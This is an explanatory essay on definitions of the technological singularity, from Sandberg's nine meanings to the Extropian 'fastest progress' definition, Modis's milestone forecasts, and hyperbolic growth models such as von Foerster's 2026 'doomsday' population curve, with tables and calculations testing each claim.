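# Definitions of the technological singularity, and what turns a definition into a testable thesis

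## What the word has meant, and how a definition differs from a thesis

The technological singularity is a supposed future break in human history caused by technology. People who use the phrase agree on little else. Some mean the arrival of machines smarter than any human. Others mean a date after which nobody can forecast anything, runaway economic growth, or the period when technological progress is fastest. Most versions since the 1980s depend on artificial intelligence.

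The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops giving an answer, as at the centre of a black hole. An early application of the word to human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not carry on in its familiar form. Later writers often print this as von Neumann's own statement, as Nikola Danaylov (2012) does in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*. It is Ulam's one-sentence summary of their conversation, and it does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the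 two men chose the word.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the singularity with intelligences greater than our own. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, about what would happen once people had created them. The entry also includes a 2001 interview in which Vinge compared his idea with von Neumann's. He thought they both expected a situation that nobody could know in advance, but that von Neumann attributed it to the advance of technology in general, while he attributed it to one particular product of technology, something smarter than a human.

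The word's meaning continued to loosen. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had written of an "intelligence explosion" without using the word "singularity", and later writers added his idea to the word's meaning. Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added the merging of people with computers. Several entries in Danaylov's list of seventeen definitions don't define the term. The list begins with an 1847 complaint about mechanical calculators and leaves the seventeenth place empty for the reader's own suggestion.

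In 2026 the term spread from futurists to chief executives. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, collects their declarations. Elon Musk made his in January and Sam Altman of OpenAI in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in its "foothills". Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observed that Altman's remark was "a claim about a word" and not about any new capability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, so far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. The complaint was fair, and in October one executive did define it. In a lecture to the International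 Monetary Fund, the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark (2026, *Import AI 477*) said he meant AI systems raising the pace of scientific and technical progress so far that humans struggle to keep up.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

The most useful inventory is *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), in which Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sorted the literature into nine meanings. He complained that writers, including Vinge in his own essay, conflated them.

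| Meaning | What happens | A proponent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
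| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces an intelligence greater than the human | The Singularity Institute, a research group |
| E. Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, such as a posthuman successor | Valentin Turchin, cyberneticist |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, physicist |
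| H. Inflection point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | The Extropians, a futurist movement |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | Hardly anyone |

Sandberg's main groups of definitions are accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion (with superintelligence as its result). He adds that people may also misunderstand each other about whether a single system or small group pulls far ahead or the whole world economy changes, whether this takes days or centuries, and whether "the singularity" is an event or the long process that leads up to it.

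The nine meanings don't all describe the same thing, as A and D show. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine ability rises by the same amount every year while human ability stays constant. If human ability is 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year, they reach the human level in year 18 and twice that level, 200, in year 38. If 200 counts as superintelligence, D has come true without any acceleration. The change might still *feel* sudden, because people notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it. Machines would seem dim for years and then appear to leap ahead.

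Sandberg also describes a standard economic model in which each industry buys from the others and all output goes back into production. Such an economy grows exponentially, which satisfies A, without requiring any mind to become more intelligent. So evidence for accelerating change is not in itself evidence for superintelligence, and the arrival of superintelligence would not prove that change had accelerated.

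Much of the quarrel of July 2026 seems to depend on which meaning is used. Shivam reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied to Altman that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." That is correct under meaning C but close to false under meaning A, which requires only rapid progress of the right shape. Two people could therefore agree about every fact of AI development and still disagree about Altman's sentence because they define the singularity differently.

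Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, went further in 2007. According to Danaylov, he held that many of the definitions are incompatible and do not support one another. H and I are clearly incompatible if they concern the same quantity, because a curve that slows down towards a ceiling cannot also rise to infinity.

### Three ways to grow

Several of the nine meanings are about the shape of a curve, and three shapes account for nearly all of the discussion.

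Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, as savings do at fixed interest, so every doubling takes the same time. Logistic growth looks almost the same at first, but it slows to zero as the quantity approaches a ceiling. The rate of change peaks at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then falls. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives an infinite value at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

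All three quantities in the table start at 1. The exponential quantity doubles every ten years, the logistic one has a ceiling of 16, and the hyperbolic one becomes infinite in year 40.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 30 | 8 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 35 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 39 | 14.9 | 8.0 (inflection point) | 40 |
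| 40 | 16 | 8.3 | infinite |
| 60 | 64 | 13.0 | no value |

For the first ten years, the exponential and logistic columns are so close that slightly noisy data would make them hard to tell apart. The hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the three for thirty years and overtakes the other two only in the last stretch before its date.

An exponential curve has no special point. It grows by the same factor every decade, and the past always looks flat from the present. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman described AI as moving along an exponential curve on which no single moment stands out as the tipping point. That may well be accurate, but then he cannot use the curve to establish that the singularity is happening now and was not ten years ago. He needs some further criterion, such as a level of ability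 that machines have reached.

"Inflection point" is ambiguous too. In business it means the moment when growth takes off. *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, in The Week, uses it in roughly that sense, for the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself. In mathematics, the inflection point of a logistic curve is where growth starts to slow. Sandberg's meaning H uses the phrase in the mathematical sense, so a reader who assumes the business sense will get the claim backwards.

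No physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation expands at the speed of light, its volume grows only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. He finds the limit less obvious for knowledge. There may be only so many useful facts to discover, in which case knowledge would follow a logistic curve.

The hyperbolic column describes growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg thinks some critics are wrong to dismiss the whole subject on the grounds that infinite values are unphysical, since hardly anyone claims that progress will really become infinite. A hyperbolic formula can fit the data well for a long time and then fail near that date, because something the model leaves out takes over. The date is at most a warning that the present pattern cannot last beyond it.

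### Definitions, theses and arguments

A definition of "heatwave", a less loaded word than "singularity", might be three days in a row above 28 degrees. Someone else might prefer five days, or 30 degrees, and neither person would be mistaken about the weather.

"Leeds will have a heatwave next July" is a thesis because it asserts something about the world that temperature readings could show to be wrong. It is testable because anyone can say before July which readings would count against it. "Leeds will have a heatwave one day" is a much weaker thesis because no number of cool summers would refute it.

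An argument gives reasons for a thesis. Suppose a forecaster argues that whenever high pressure sits over northern England for a week in July, Leeds has three days above 28 degrees. High pressure will sit over northern England for a week next July, so Leeds will have a heatwave then. This argument is valid, which means only that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The premises may still be false. The high pressure might never come, or it might come with a cold wind off the North Sea. In that case the forecaster has given no good reason for the conclusion, though Leeds may have a heatwave anyway. The argument "Leeds had a heatwave last July, so it will have one next July" has the opposite fault. Its premise may be true, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

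If a "heatwave" is redefined as the three warmest consecutive days of the year, Leeds is certain to have one next year, however cold it is. A forecast of a heatwave can then no longer be wrong, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to wear.

A definition can make a sentence true without showing that the thing defined exists. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) defines an invented word, "raimex", as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. The definition guarantees that raimexes are rational, but not that any exist. Sentences about the singularity often work the same way. If the word means the point past which technology escapes human control, then "after the singularity, humans will not control technology" is true by definition, even if the singularity never comes.

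Definitions can still be useful and open to criticism, but the criticism has to suit the kind of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes stipulative definitions, which assign a meaning regardless of earlier use, from descriptive ones, which have to fit the way people already use the word. Between them is explication, which keeps some central uses of a word and revises the rest for a purpose. Most definitions of the singularity are probably best read as explications. A critic can fairly object that such a definition picks out nothing worth having a word for, but not that it is false.

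The Stripe letter offers good data but no settled meaning for "singularity", a term the Collisons themselves called "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn gives the company's figures for the period since January 2026: incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50% on the year before, and the median new business earned 50% more than its counterpart in the 2025 cohort had at the same stage. He also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis, which found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. These figures are decent evidence that AI tools help people start businesses alone, but they are next to no evidence of a singularity under meaning D. Meaning A is a claim about the shape of a curve, and one striking year is too short a period to support it.

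Marcus, on the other side, has a similar difficulty. He rightly tries several definitions in turn and finds that the world satisfies none of them. For instance, people can still switch the systems off and have not merged with computers. But he also cites, as evidence against the singularity, employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and have been hiring again. This is evidence against it only if the word implies that machines have taken over most human work, which few of the standard definitions do.

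### Six questions

Six questions are enough to find out whether a proposed meaning of "singularity" comes with a thesis attached, and how good the thesis is.

1. What quantity or event does it name? "Progress" is not yet a quantity. Output per person is one, and so is the length of task that a machine can complete.
2. What are the premises? A bare definition has none.
3. Does the conclusion follow from them? If it does not, their truth is no help.
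4. Does the conclusion say more than the definition does? The warmest three days of the year fail here.
5. What would follow if it were true? A thesis can be correct and make no difference to what anyone should expect or do.
6. What observation would count against it? If its defenders can name none in advance, it is not testable.

Clark's lecture is a good test case because he offers both a definition and reasons. The quantity is the pace of science and technology relative to what people can follow. His premises are that AI systems already do much of software development (he says Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years) and that the same will happen in science and robotics. He concludes that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. This conclusion goes well beyond his definition, and he draws consequences from it that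 include great wealth and great danger.

His argument is weaker on the third question, because its conclusion needs another premise, that the work AI takes over is the work that holds science back. Kahn's account of events in mathematics gives some reason to doubt this. In October OpenAI released 722 papers written by an AI model on more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians may need months or even years to work through the proofs. People are certainly struggling to keep up, as Clark's definition requires. But if checking is the slow step, established knowledge grows much more slowly than the number of papers.

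Clark's evidence is also weaker than his conclusion. He tells his audience that there is now convincing evidence that the singularity has begun, but then describes the achievements of 2026 as "the first signs" that AI systems "may be capable" of science at the frontier. First signs of a capability do not prove that the pace has changed. Clark also has a stake in the conclusion as a founder of a company that sells such systems, and he acknowledges when introducing the lecture that he plays a part in the events he describes.

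He answers the last question better than most, perhaps without meaning to. He starts from the fact that research productivity has been falling in most countries for half a century, as the number of researchers has grown and ideas seem to have become harder to find. If that decline continued for another ten years with AI systems at work in every laboratory, it would be strong evidence against his thesis.

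## The Extropian definition: the time of fastest progress

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use science and technology to overcome the limits of human nature, including ageing and death. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and readers who liked its ideas named themselves after it. According to *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, Extropians tended to favour space development, life extension, artificial intelligence and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Most were libertarians, but they did not agree with one another on everything.

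The list of questions and answers comes from the 1990s website of their Extropy Institute. An editor who signs as "rpm" selected the entries in the online copy, added new material and last updated it in January 2011. A remark about processor speeds levelling off at about 5 GHz must have been added, because the calculation beside it concerns a 300 MHz computer in 1998. The closing paragraph is probably also an addition. It suggests that the pace of important events best fits a formula that becomes infinite at a date in the near future. That contradicts the original definition, in which progress reaches a top speed and then slows down.

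### From feedback to a fastest moment

In the original entry, the singularity is the time when technological progress is most rapid. The reasoning behind it is short:

1. A new technology, such as agriculture, allows the population to grow.
2. A larger population has more brains at work, so the next technology arrives sooner. Progress therefore accelerates.
3. Progress will slow down as technology approaches fundamental limits, such as the speed of light.
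4. So there will be a time when progress is fastest.

Krieger and colleagues call this time singular because it happens only once in human history.

The conclusion follows if the slowdown is permanent. A rate of progress that starts low, climbs and eventually falls back for good must have a highest value somewhere. But the premises allow progress to come in several waves, each with its own peak, and nobody could tell which peak was the highest until the last wave had passed. The premises also don't establish that the highest peak is in the future.

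The third step is the most open to dispute. Sandberg's doubt about whether knowledge has a ceiling applies here, and the physical limit he gives is loose. An object one metre in radius that weighs a kilogram can hold at most about 10^43 bits. A one-terabyte disk holds about 10^13 bits, so storage could double a hundred times before reaching that limit, which would take two centuries at one doubling every two years.

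### Yudkowsky's objection

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that the Extropian FAQ used to define the singularity as the inflection point, when technological development is "at its fastest" and about to slow down. He used this as his example of a bad definition. He sorted singularity ideas into three schools and complained that definitions outside them usually lacked separate premises and conclusions. He asked what made the inflection point an interesting moment in history, apart from the definition, and what its consequences would be. He argued that a school of thought, or even a thesis, needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition".

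The first part of the complaint does not fairly describe the entry in the online copy, which does have premises. The premises are also separate, since someone could accept that larger populations invent faster and still deny that technology is near any limit. Yudkowsky may have had a shorter version in mind. His wording does not appear in that copy, but C2 Wiki's *The Singularity*, an old discussion page, has almost the same phrase with no reasoning.

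Even so, the argument establishes very little. A sunflower grows slowly as a seedling, shoots up in early summer and stops before autumn, so it must have a fastest day of growth. Knowing this doesn't help a gardener predict when that day will come or how tall the plant will be, and it gives no reason to do anything on that day. The same is true of almost anything that starts slowly and eventually reaches a limit. The Extropian conclusion does rule out progress that accelerates for ever, but only because the third step already does.

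The entry contains no answer to Yudkowsky's question about consequences. The fastest moment happens only once, but that is not an interesting consequence, since the same is true of the rainiest day in the history of Leeds.

### How long the fastest moment lasts

The logistic equation, which Sandberg uses to model this definition, shows what else is missing:

X' = r(K − X)X

Here X is the amount of knowledge or technology, K is its ceiling, r is a constant and X' is the rate at which X grows. While X is tiny, the bracket is almost equal to K, so the initial growth rate is rK.

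The right-hand side multiplies out to rKX − rX². Its graph against X is an upside-down parabola that is zero at X = 0 and X = K. The parabola peaks midway between these points, so progress is fastest at X = K/2.

To find out how long the rise takes, let t₀ be the date of the peak. The solution of the equation can then be written as

X/(K − X) = e^(rK(t − t₀))

The left-hand side is 1/9 when X is 10% of the ceiling and 9 when X is 90%. This 81-fold growth takes ln 81/(rK), or about 4.39/(rK), and the rate of progress stays above a third of its peak throughout. The same solution gives the time the rate takes to fall by a tenth after the peak, which is roughly when a careful observer might begin to notice that the peak had passed.

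| Initial growth rate (rK) | Rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Wait after the peak until the rate has dropped by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 439 years | 65 years |
| 3% a year | 146 years | 22 years |
| 10% a year | 44 years | 7 years |
| 30% a year | 15 years | 2 years |

At 3% a year, the rise takes about 146 years. Nobody would live through all of it, and historians would probably call it an era. At 30%, it takes about 15 years. Sandberg calls the transition "historically very brief", which is reasonable in either case when compared with the whole existence of our species. But whether people would experience the singularity as an event depends on rK, and the Extropian definition doesn't specify its value.

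The definition also leaves "fastest" ambiguous. The amount added each year peaks halfway to the ceiling, but the percentage growth rate, r(K − X), is highest at the start and keeps falling, reaching half its initial value at the supposed singularity.

A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, but other equations put that point elsewhere. The population feedback in the FAQ suggests that percentage growth should rise for a while as technology improves, which never happens on a logistic curve. It does happen with the equation X' = r(K − X)X², where growth is fastest at two-thirds of the ceiling.

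### Where 2035 came from

Krieger and colleagues give 2035 as the most common guess for the "near edge" of the singularity. Their strongest argument about timing is a calculation from 1998. They estimate that the brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10^17 bits a second. A 300 MHz chip that handled 64 bits at a time processed 1.9 × 10^10 bits a second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, an employer could buy about 100 complete computers, which together processed roughly 2 × 10^12 bits a second. The brain's estimated rate was about 50,000 times higher than that.

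The amount of computing that a given sum could buy had been doubling about every two years. Sixteen doublings multiply it by 65,536, slightly more than the gap, so closing the gap takes about 32 years, which gives 2030. Krieger and colleagues do not explain why the common guess is five years later, though a doubling time of 2.4 years would account for it. The inputs are too rough for the difference to matter much. For example, if neurons fire at most 100 times a second, the gap closes almost seven years earlier.

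A more serious fault is that the calculation dates the wrong event. Krieger and colleagues expect the total brainpower of humans and computers to "begin to take a rapid jump upward" at the end of the 32 years. That is the start of a surge, but their definition concerns the moment when a surge is fastest and about to slow. Dating that moment would require an estimate of the ceiling, which a steady doubling of computing power does not provide.

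### Modis's dated forecasts

Theodore Modis, a forecaster at Growth Dynamics in Switzerland, has done much more to make the idea testable. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), he collected 302 dates of major events from thirteen lists, whose sources include scientists, an encyclopedia, a museum and Modis himself. He grouped the dates into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap.

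"Complexity" here therefore restates how close together the milestones are. Modis argues that they have been crowding together along a logistic curve and will soon spread out again. He put the fastest change at about 1990. If the crowding were exponential instead, milestones as great as the internet would have been arriving five days apart after another 25 years. He rejected that hypothesis partly on common sense. His statistical reason was weaker, a confidence level of 70% for the logistic curve against 30% for the exponential. As *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes, the same milestones can be read as half a logistic curve or as the run-up to a singularity, and Ray Kurzweil has used them to argue for a singularity.

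The two curves gave very different dates for the five milestones after the internet, which Modis places in 1995. The dates below are from *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024, first published in 2022).

| Milestone after the internet | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
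| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis (2020) updated his forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* and reported that the exponential milestones due by then had not appeared. In the 2022 article, he counted all five as missing. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then accepted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. The exponential forecast had failed badly, because only one milestone had appeared instead of five. The logistic forecast did better, but the milestone came ten years earlier than it predicted.

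Modis refitted the curve to fourteen milestones in human history, beginning with the domestication of fire. He now expects the next one in 2050–2052 and another in 2085–2092. The most recent dates, as Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, lists them, are these:

| Milestone | Date | Years since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 287 |
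| Modern physics, electricity, the car | 1903 | 103 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, the transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 46 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2023 | 28 |

The last gap is the shortest. In the full list of fourteen, no milestone took longer to arrive than the one before it, so the downward half of the curve is entirely forecast. Even a milestone in 2050 would not show a slowdown, because the gap would be 27 years. The first clear sign of a slowdown would be the longer wait after that. But a couple of undisputed milestones before 2045 would be strong evidence against Modis, whereas no one can name such evidence against the FAQ.

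The estimated peak has also moved by about thirty years in less than twenty-five. In 2002 it was about 1990, and on the latest curve AI is at the highest point. Modis has become more cautious too. In 2026 he writes that complexity "may be" at its historical peak, and he calls it an open question whether the acceleration will continue.

Choosing the milestones takes a lot of judgement. The data for the 2025 fit include lists by the astronomer Carl Sagan, by a Nobel laureate in chemistry and by ChatGPT, whose list Modis checked and edited. He recalls being told that Facebook belonged on his list and doubting that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. He has also wondered whether the acceleration might be an illusion, since people remember recent events better than distant ones. He answers that the greatest events are not forgotten, and that the bend in the curve depends mainly on the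 six milestones since the Renaissance, a period with good records. That is a fair answer to the worry about forgetting, but it doesn't address the worry that people overrate what has just happened, and Modis added AI only two years after the date he gives it.

Modis offers population growth as independent support. His logistic fit to world population has its largest annual increase in 1997, and the complexity peak follows about 23 to 25 years later, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a falling population means less innovation. Modis changes this to the much stronger claim that slower population growth means less innovation. If more brains produce faster invention, as Krieger and colleagues hold, invention should keep accelerating as long as the population rises at all. Modis acknowledges that the match in timing is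 not proof.

Unlike the FAQ, he draws consequences. He thinks that humans thrive while complexity is rising and will probably do less well when it falls, so he recommends slower and simpler living to flatten the curve. The essay *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also imagines life after an inflection point, but expects less stress from change, less obsolescence and more time to test technology before using it. Both forecasts start from a peak in the rate of change, yet they nearly contradict each other. Each also needs a premise about what fast change does to people, and they disagree mainly about that premise.

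### More's surge

Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, came to prefer a different definition. More and Kurzweil (2002) discussed three meanings of the word in a written exchange, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. More rejected an instantaneous break and a takeover by machines that leaves humans no part to play. He expected a "surge", a historically brief transition to a posthuman condition in which people no longer age and have far greater intelligence. He thought the rate of change would never come close to infinity, and that people would pass through the transition in stages and at different times, probably achieving very long lives before superintelligence.

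He placed the surge no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He agreed that computers would match the brain's raw power by about 2030, but was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would follow immediately. He thought forecasters tended to ignore how slowly people change their habits. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s.

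This version adds the consequences that the FAQ lacked by dropping the moment of fastest progress, since a surge can transform human life whether or not it has a peak. In August 2025, More's newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, published an essay titled "The Non-Singular Singularity", so he evidently still rejects the idea of a single decisive point.

A reader of that essay asked whether technological change was accelerating at all. By the reader's figures, American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but only 79% between 1985 and 2020. Someone who appears to be More conceded in reply that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential. The respondent added that many enthusiasts expect a sudden change of phase, that there was no sign of one in economic growth so far, and that overall technological change is hard to quantify.

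In the reader's figures, the period of fastest progress depends on the measure. If productivity is set at 100 in 1950, it was 210 in 1985 and 376 in 2020. The percentage growth was faster in the earlier period, but the absolute gain was larger in the later one, at 166 against 110. Someone who applied the Extropian definition to percentage growth could conclude that the singularity was over by 1985.

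### A version that could be wrong

In an exchange on the Extropians' mailing list, Hal and Hanson (1998) discussed how to measure progress. Hal, a contributor who signed with his first name, doubted that economic growth would be the best choice, because new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Invention and its effects could then peak decades apart, so anyone who defends the definition has to say which peak they mean.

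Suppose a defender chooses American output per hour of work, adjusted for inflation, and makes four claims. Output per hour will approach a ceiling. Its largest gain in any ten years will come in a decade that begins between 2030 and 2050. The rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling will take no more than 30 years. Afterwards, pension funds that assumed continued rapid growth will be unable to pay what they promised. This may well be false, but it is a testable thesis. Larger gains in the 2070s would refute the date, and a rise spread over a century would refute the duration. If growth slowed and the pension funds stayed solvent, that would refute the claim about pensions.

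The claim about width would be the hardest to defend. The reader's figures for 1985 to 2020 imply growth of about 1.7% a year. If output per hour is still far below its ceiling and follows a logistic curve at that rate, it will take about 260 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Fitting that rise into 30 years requires an initial growth rate of almost 15%, nearly nine times as high. Anyone defending the claim would need an argument that growth will speed up that much before any limit slows it down.

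## Economic-chain definitions: growth that feeds on itself

Growth might speed up that much if it helped cause more growth, as in the Extropians' loop between technology and population. Economic-chain definitions put the singularity at the point where such a loop runs away. The label is descriptive, and none of the authors below uses it. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* summarizes the loop as "more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas".

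Many writers argue from this loop, but few define the singularity by it. Sandberg's meaning B, in which better technology speeds up the development of still better technology, comes close. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) more strictly defines the singularity as the moment when a "level of development", which can be economic output, technology or intelligence, becomes infinite. Kendiukhov prefers this definition because anything on its way to infinity must pass every lower threshold. That is true of thresholds on the same scale, but a population could grow without limit and never contain a superintelligence. Kendiukhov also accepts that no real quantity will become infinite, so the definition, taken literally, describes something that cannot happen.

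The chain turns such a definition into a thesis because someone can check each link. More people must produce more inventions, the inventions must raise output, and the extra output must lead to more people, or to machines that do people's work. It also matters how strongly each step responds to the one before.

### Reinvestment alone

In the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output model, output feeds back into production, but the growth rate never rises. In an economy with a single industry, suppose each unit of output uses up 0.6 units of materials, and producing one unit a year requires 4 units of equipment. If households consume nothing, the remaining 0.4 units all become new equipment, which raises next year's output by 0.1 units. Output therefore grows by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years, whatever the economy's size.

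With many industries, X is a list of their outputs, M is a table of the materials they use up and E is a table of the equipment they need. When all output goes back into production,

X(next year) = [1 + E⁻¹(1 − M)] X(this year)

The bracketed term is the same every year, so growth settles at a constant percentage. (Sandberg uses different letters and has one sign reversed, but his conclusion is correct.) If the equipment needed fell from 4 units to 2, growth would double to 20%, but the model cannot produce that fall because its technology never changes.

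This result also holds for machines that build machines. Krieger and colleagues thought that machines "99% capable" of copying themselves would have dramatic economic effects, but they gave no calculation. If machines supply a share c of everything needed to make a machine and people supply the rest, 1 − c, each unit of human input produces 1/(1 − c) times as many machines as it would if people supplied everything.

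| Share supplied by machines | Machines built with the human input that used to build one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

If the human workforce stays the same size and the share stays at 99%, production rises a hundredfold and then stops rising. At 100% the formula divides by zero, which means only that human input no longer limits production. The machines still need time and materials to copy themselves, so their number grows exponentially.

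### Kremer's loop

The economist Michael Kremer lets technology improve as the population grows. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, builds the loop from three premises, which look like this in Sandberg's notation:

1. Output Y depends on technology A and population L. Because the amount of land does not change, each extra worker adds less than the one before: Y = Y₀(AL)^(1 − a), where a is between 0 and 1.
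2. Output per person stays at a subsistence level, ȳ, because people turn any surplus into more children: Y = ȳL.
3. A larger population contains more inventors, who build on existing technology: A' = BLA, where B measures how productive they are.

Putting the first two together gives ȳL = Y₀(AL)^(1 − a), or

ȳL^a = Y₀A^(1 − a)

So the population can grow only if technology improves. In terms of percentage growth rates, this is

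a(L'/L) = (1 − a)(A'/A)

The third premise makes A'/A equal to BL. Substituting that and multiplying by L gives

L' = [B(1 − a)/a]L²

The percentage growth rate, L'/L, is now proportional to the population. If a population of one billion grows by 0.5% a year, a population of two billion grows by 1% and one of four billion by 2%.

If s stands for the bracketed expression, the solution is L = 1/(s(T − t)), where T is the date at which the population becomes infinite. The time left before T is therefore 1/(sL), so each doubling of the population uses up half the time that remained when it began.

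| Population | Time the doubling takes |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 100 years |
| 2 to 4 billion | 50 years |
| 4 to 8 billion | 25 years |
| 8 to 16 billion | 12.5 years |

All the later doublings fit into another 12.5 years.

### When growth reaches infinity

Leontief's economy and Kremer's population are both cases of a general equation, X' = gX^p, with p = 1 for the first and p = 2 for the second. The equation implies that X^(1 − p) changes at a constant rate, g(1 − p). If p is greater than 1, X^(1 − p) is a fraction with X in the denominator, and it falls steadily until it reaches zero. At that moment X is infinite. Starting from X₀, this takes

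X₀^(1 − p)/(g(p − 1))

Kendiukhov derives the same waiting time for artificial intelligence and points out that it grows without limit as p falls towards 1. The table assumes X initially grows by 2% a year.

| p | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until X is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | never |
| 1 | the same | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 500 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 100 years |
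| 2 | 50% shorter | 50 years |

Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, says the most solid finding from such models is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. This is right in the long run, but the economy in the table with p = 1.1 would take a century to go from 2% growth to 2.5%. Knowing that p is above 1 is therefore of little use without an estimate of how far above.

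Some economists insist that p must equal 1. Sandberg quotes a paper that excludes higher values because they would give infinite knowledge in finite time, which it considers impossible, and lower values because they would mean that knowledge started from nothing at a definite date in the past. This is a bad way to choose a premise because, as Sandberg objects, a model need not hold for all time.

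### Friday, 13 November 2026

One such curve came with a date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. They reasoned that most animals compete with one another as their numbers rise, but that people can communicate and so form coalitions against nature. A larger human population might therefore grow faster. The curve that fitted their data best was

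N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the general equation, p is about 2.01. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average, and the population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Heinz von Foerster had trained as a magician, according to the historian MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, and he stayed deadpan whenever he defended the article. When the day came, researchers held a conference in Vienna, in a reception room that Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) calls "reassuringly spacious".

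The actual populations up to 1990 in the table below come from Kremer. The figure for 2000 is the 6 billion given by the economic historian DeLong (1998). For 2020, 7info's Russian article *Самый страшный день 2026 года. Возможен конец света* gives barely 8 billion, and for 2026, Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026) cites the United Nations estimate.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual as a share of the formula |
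|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 108% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 112% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 106% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 | 87% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 8 | 30% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 4% |

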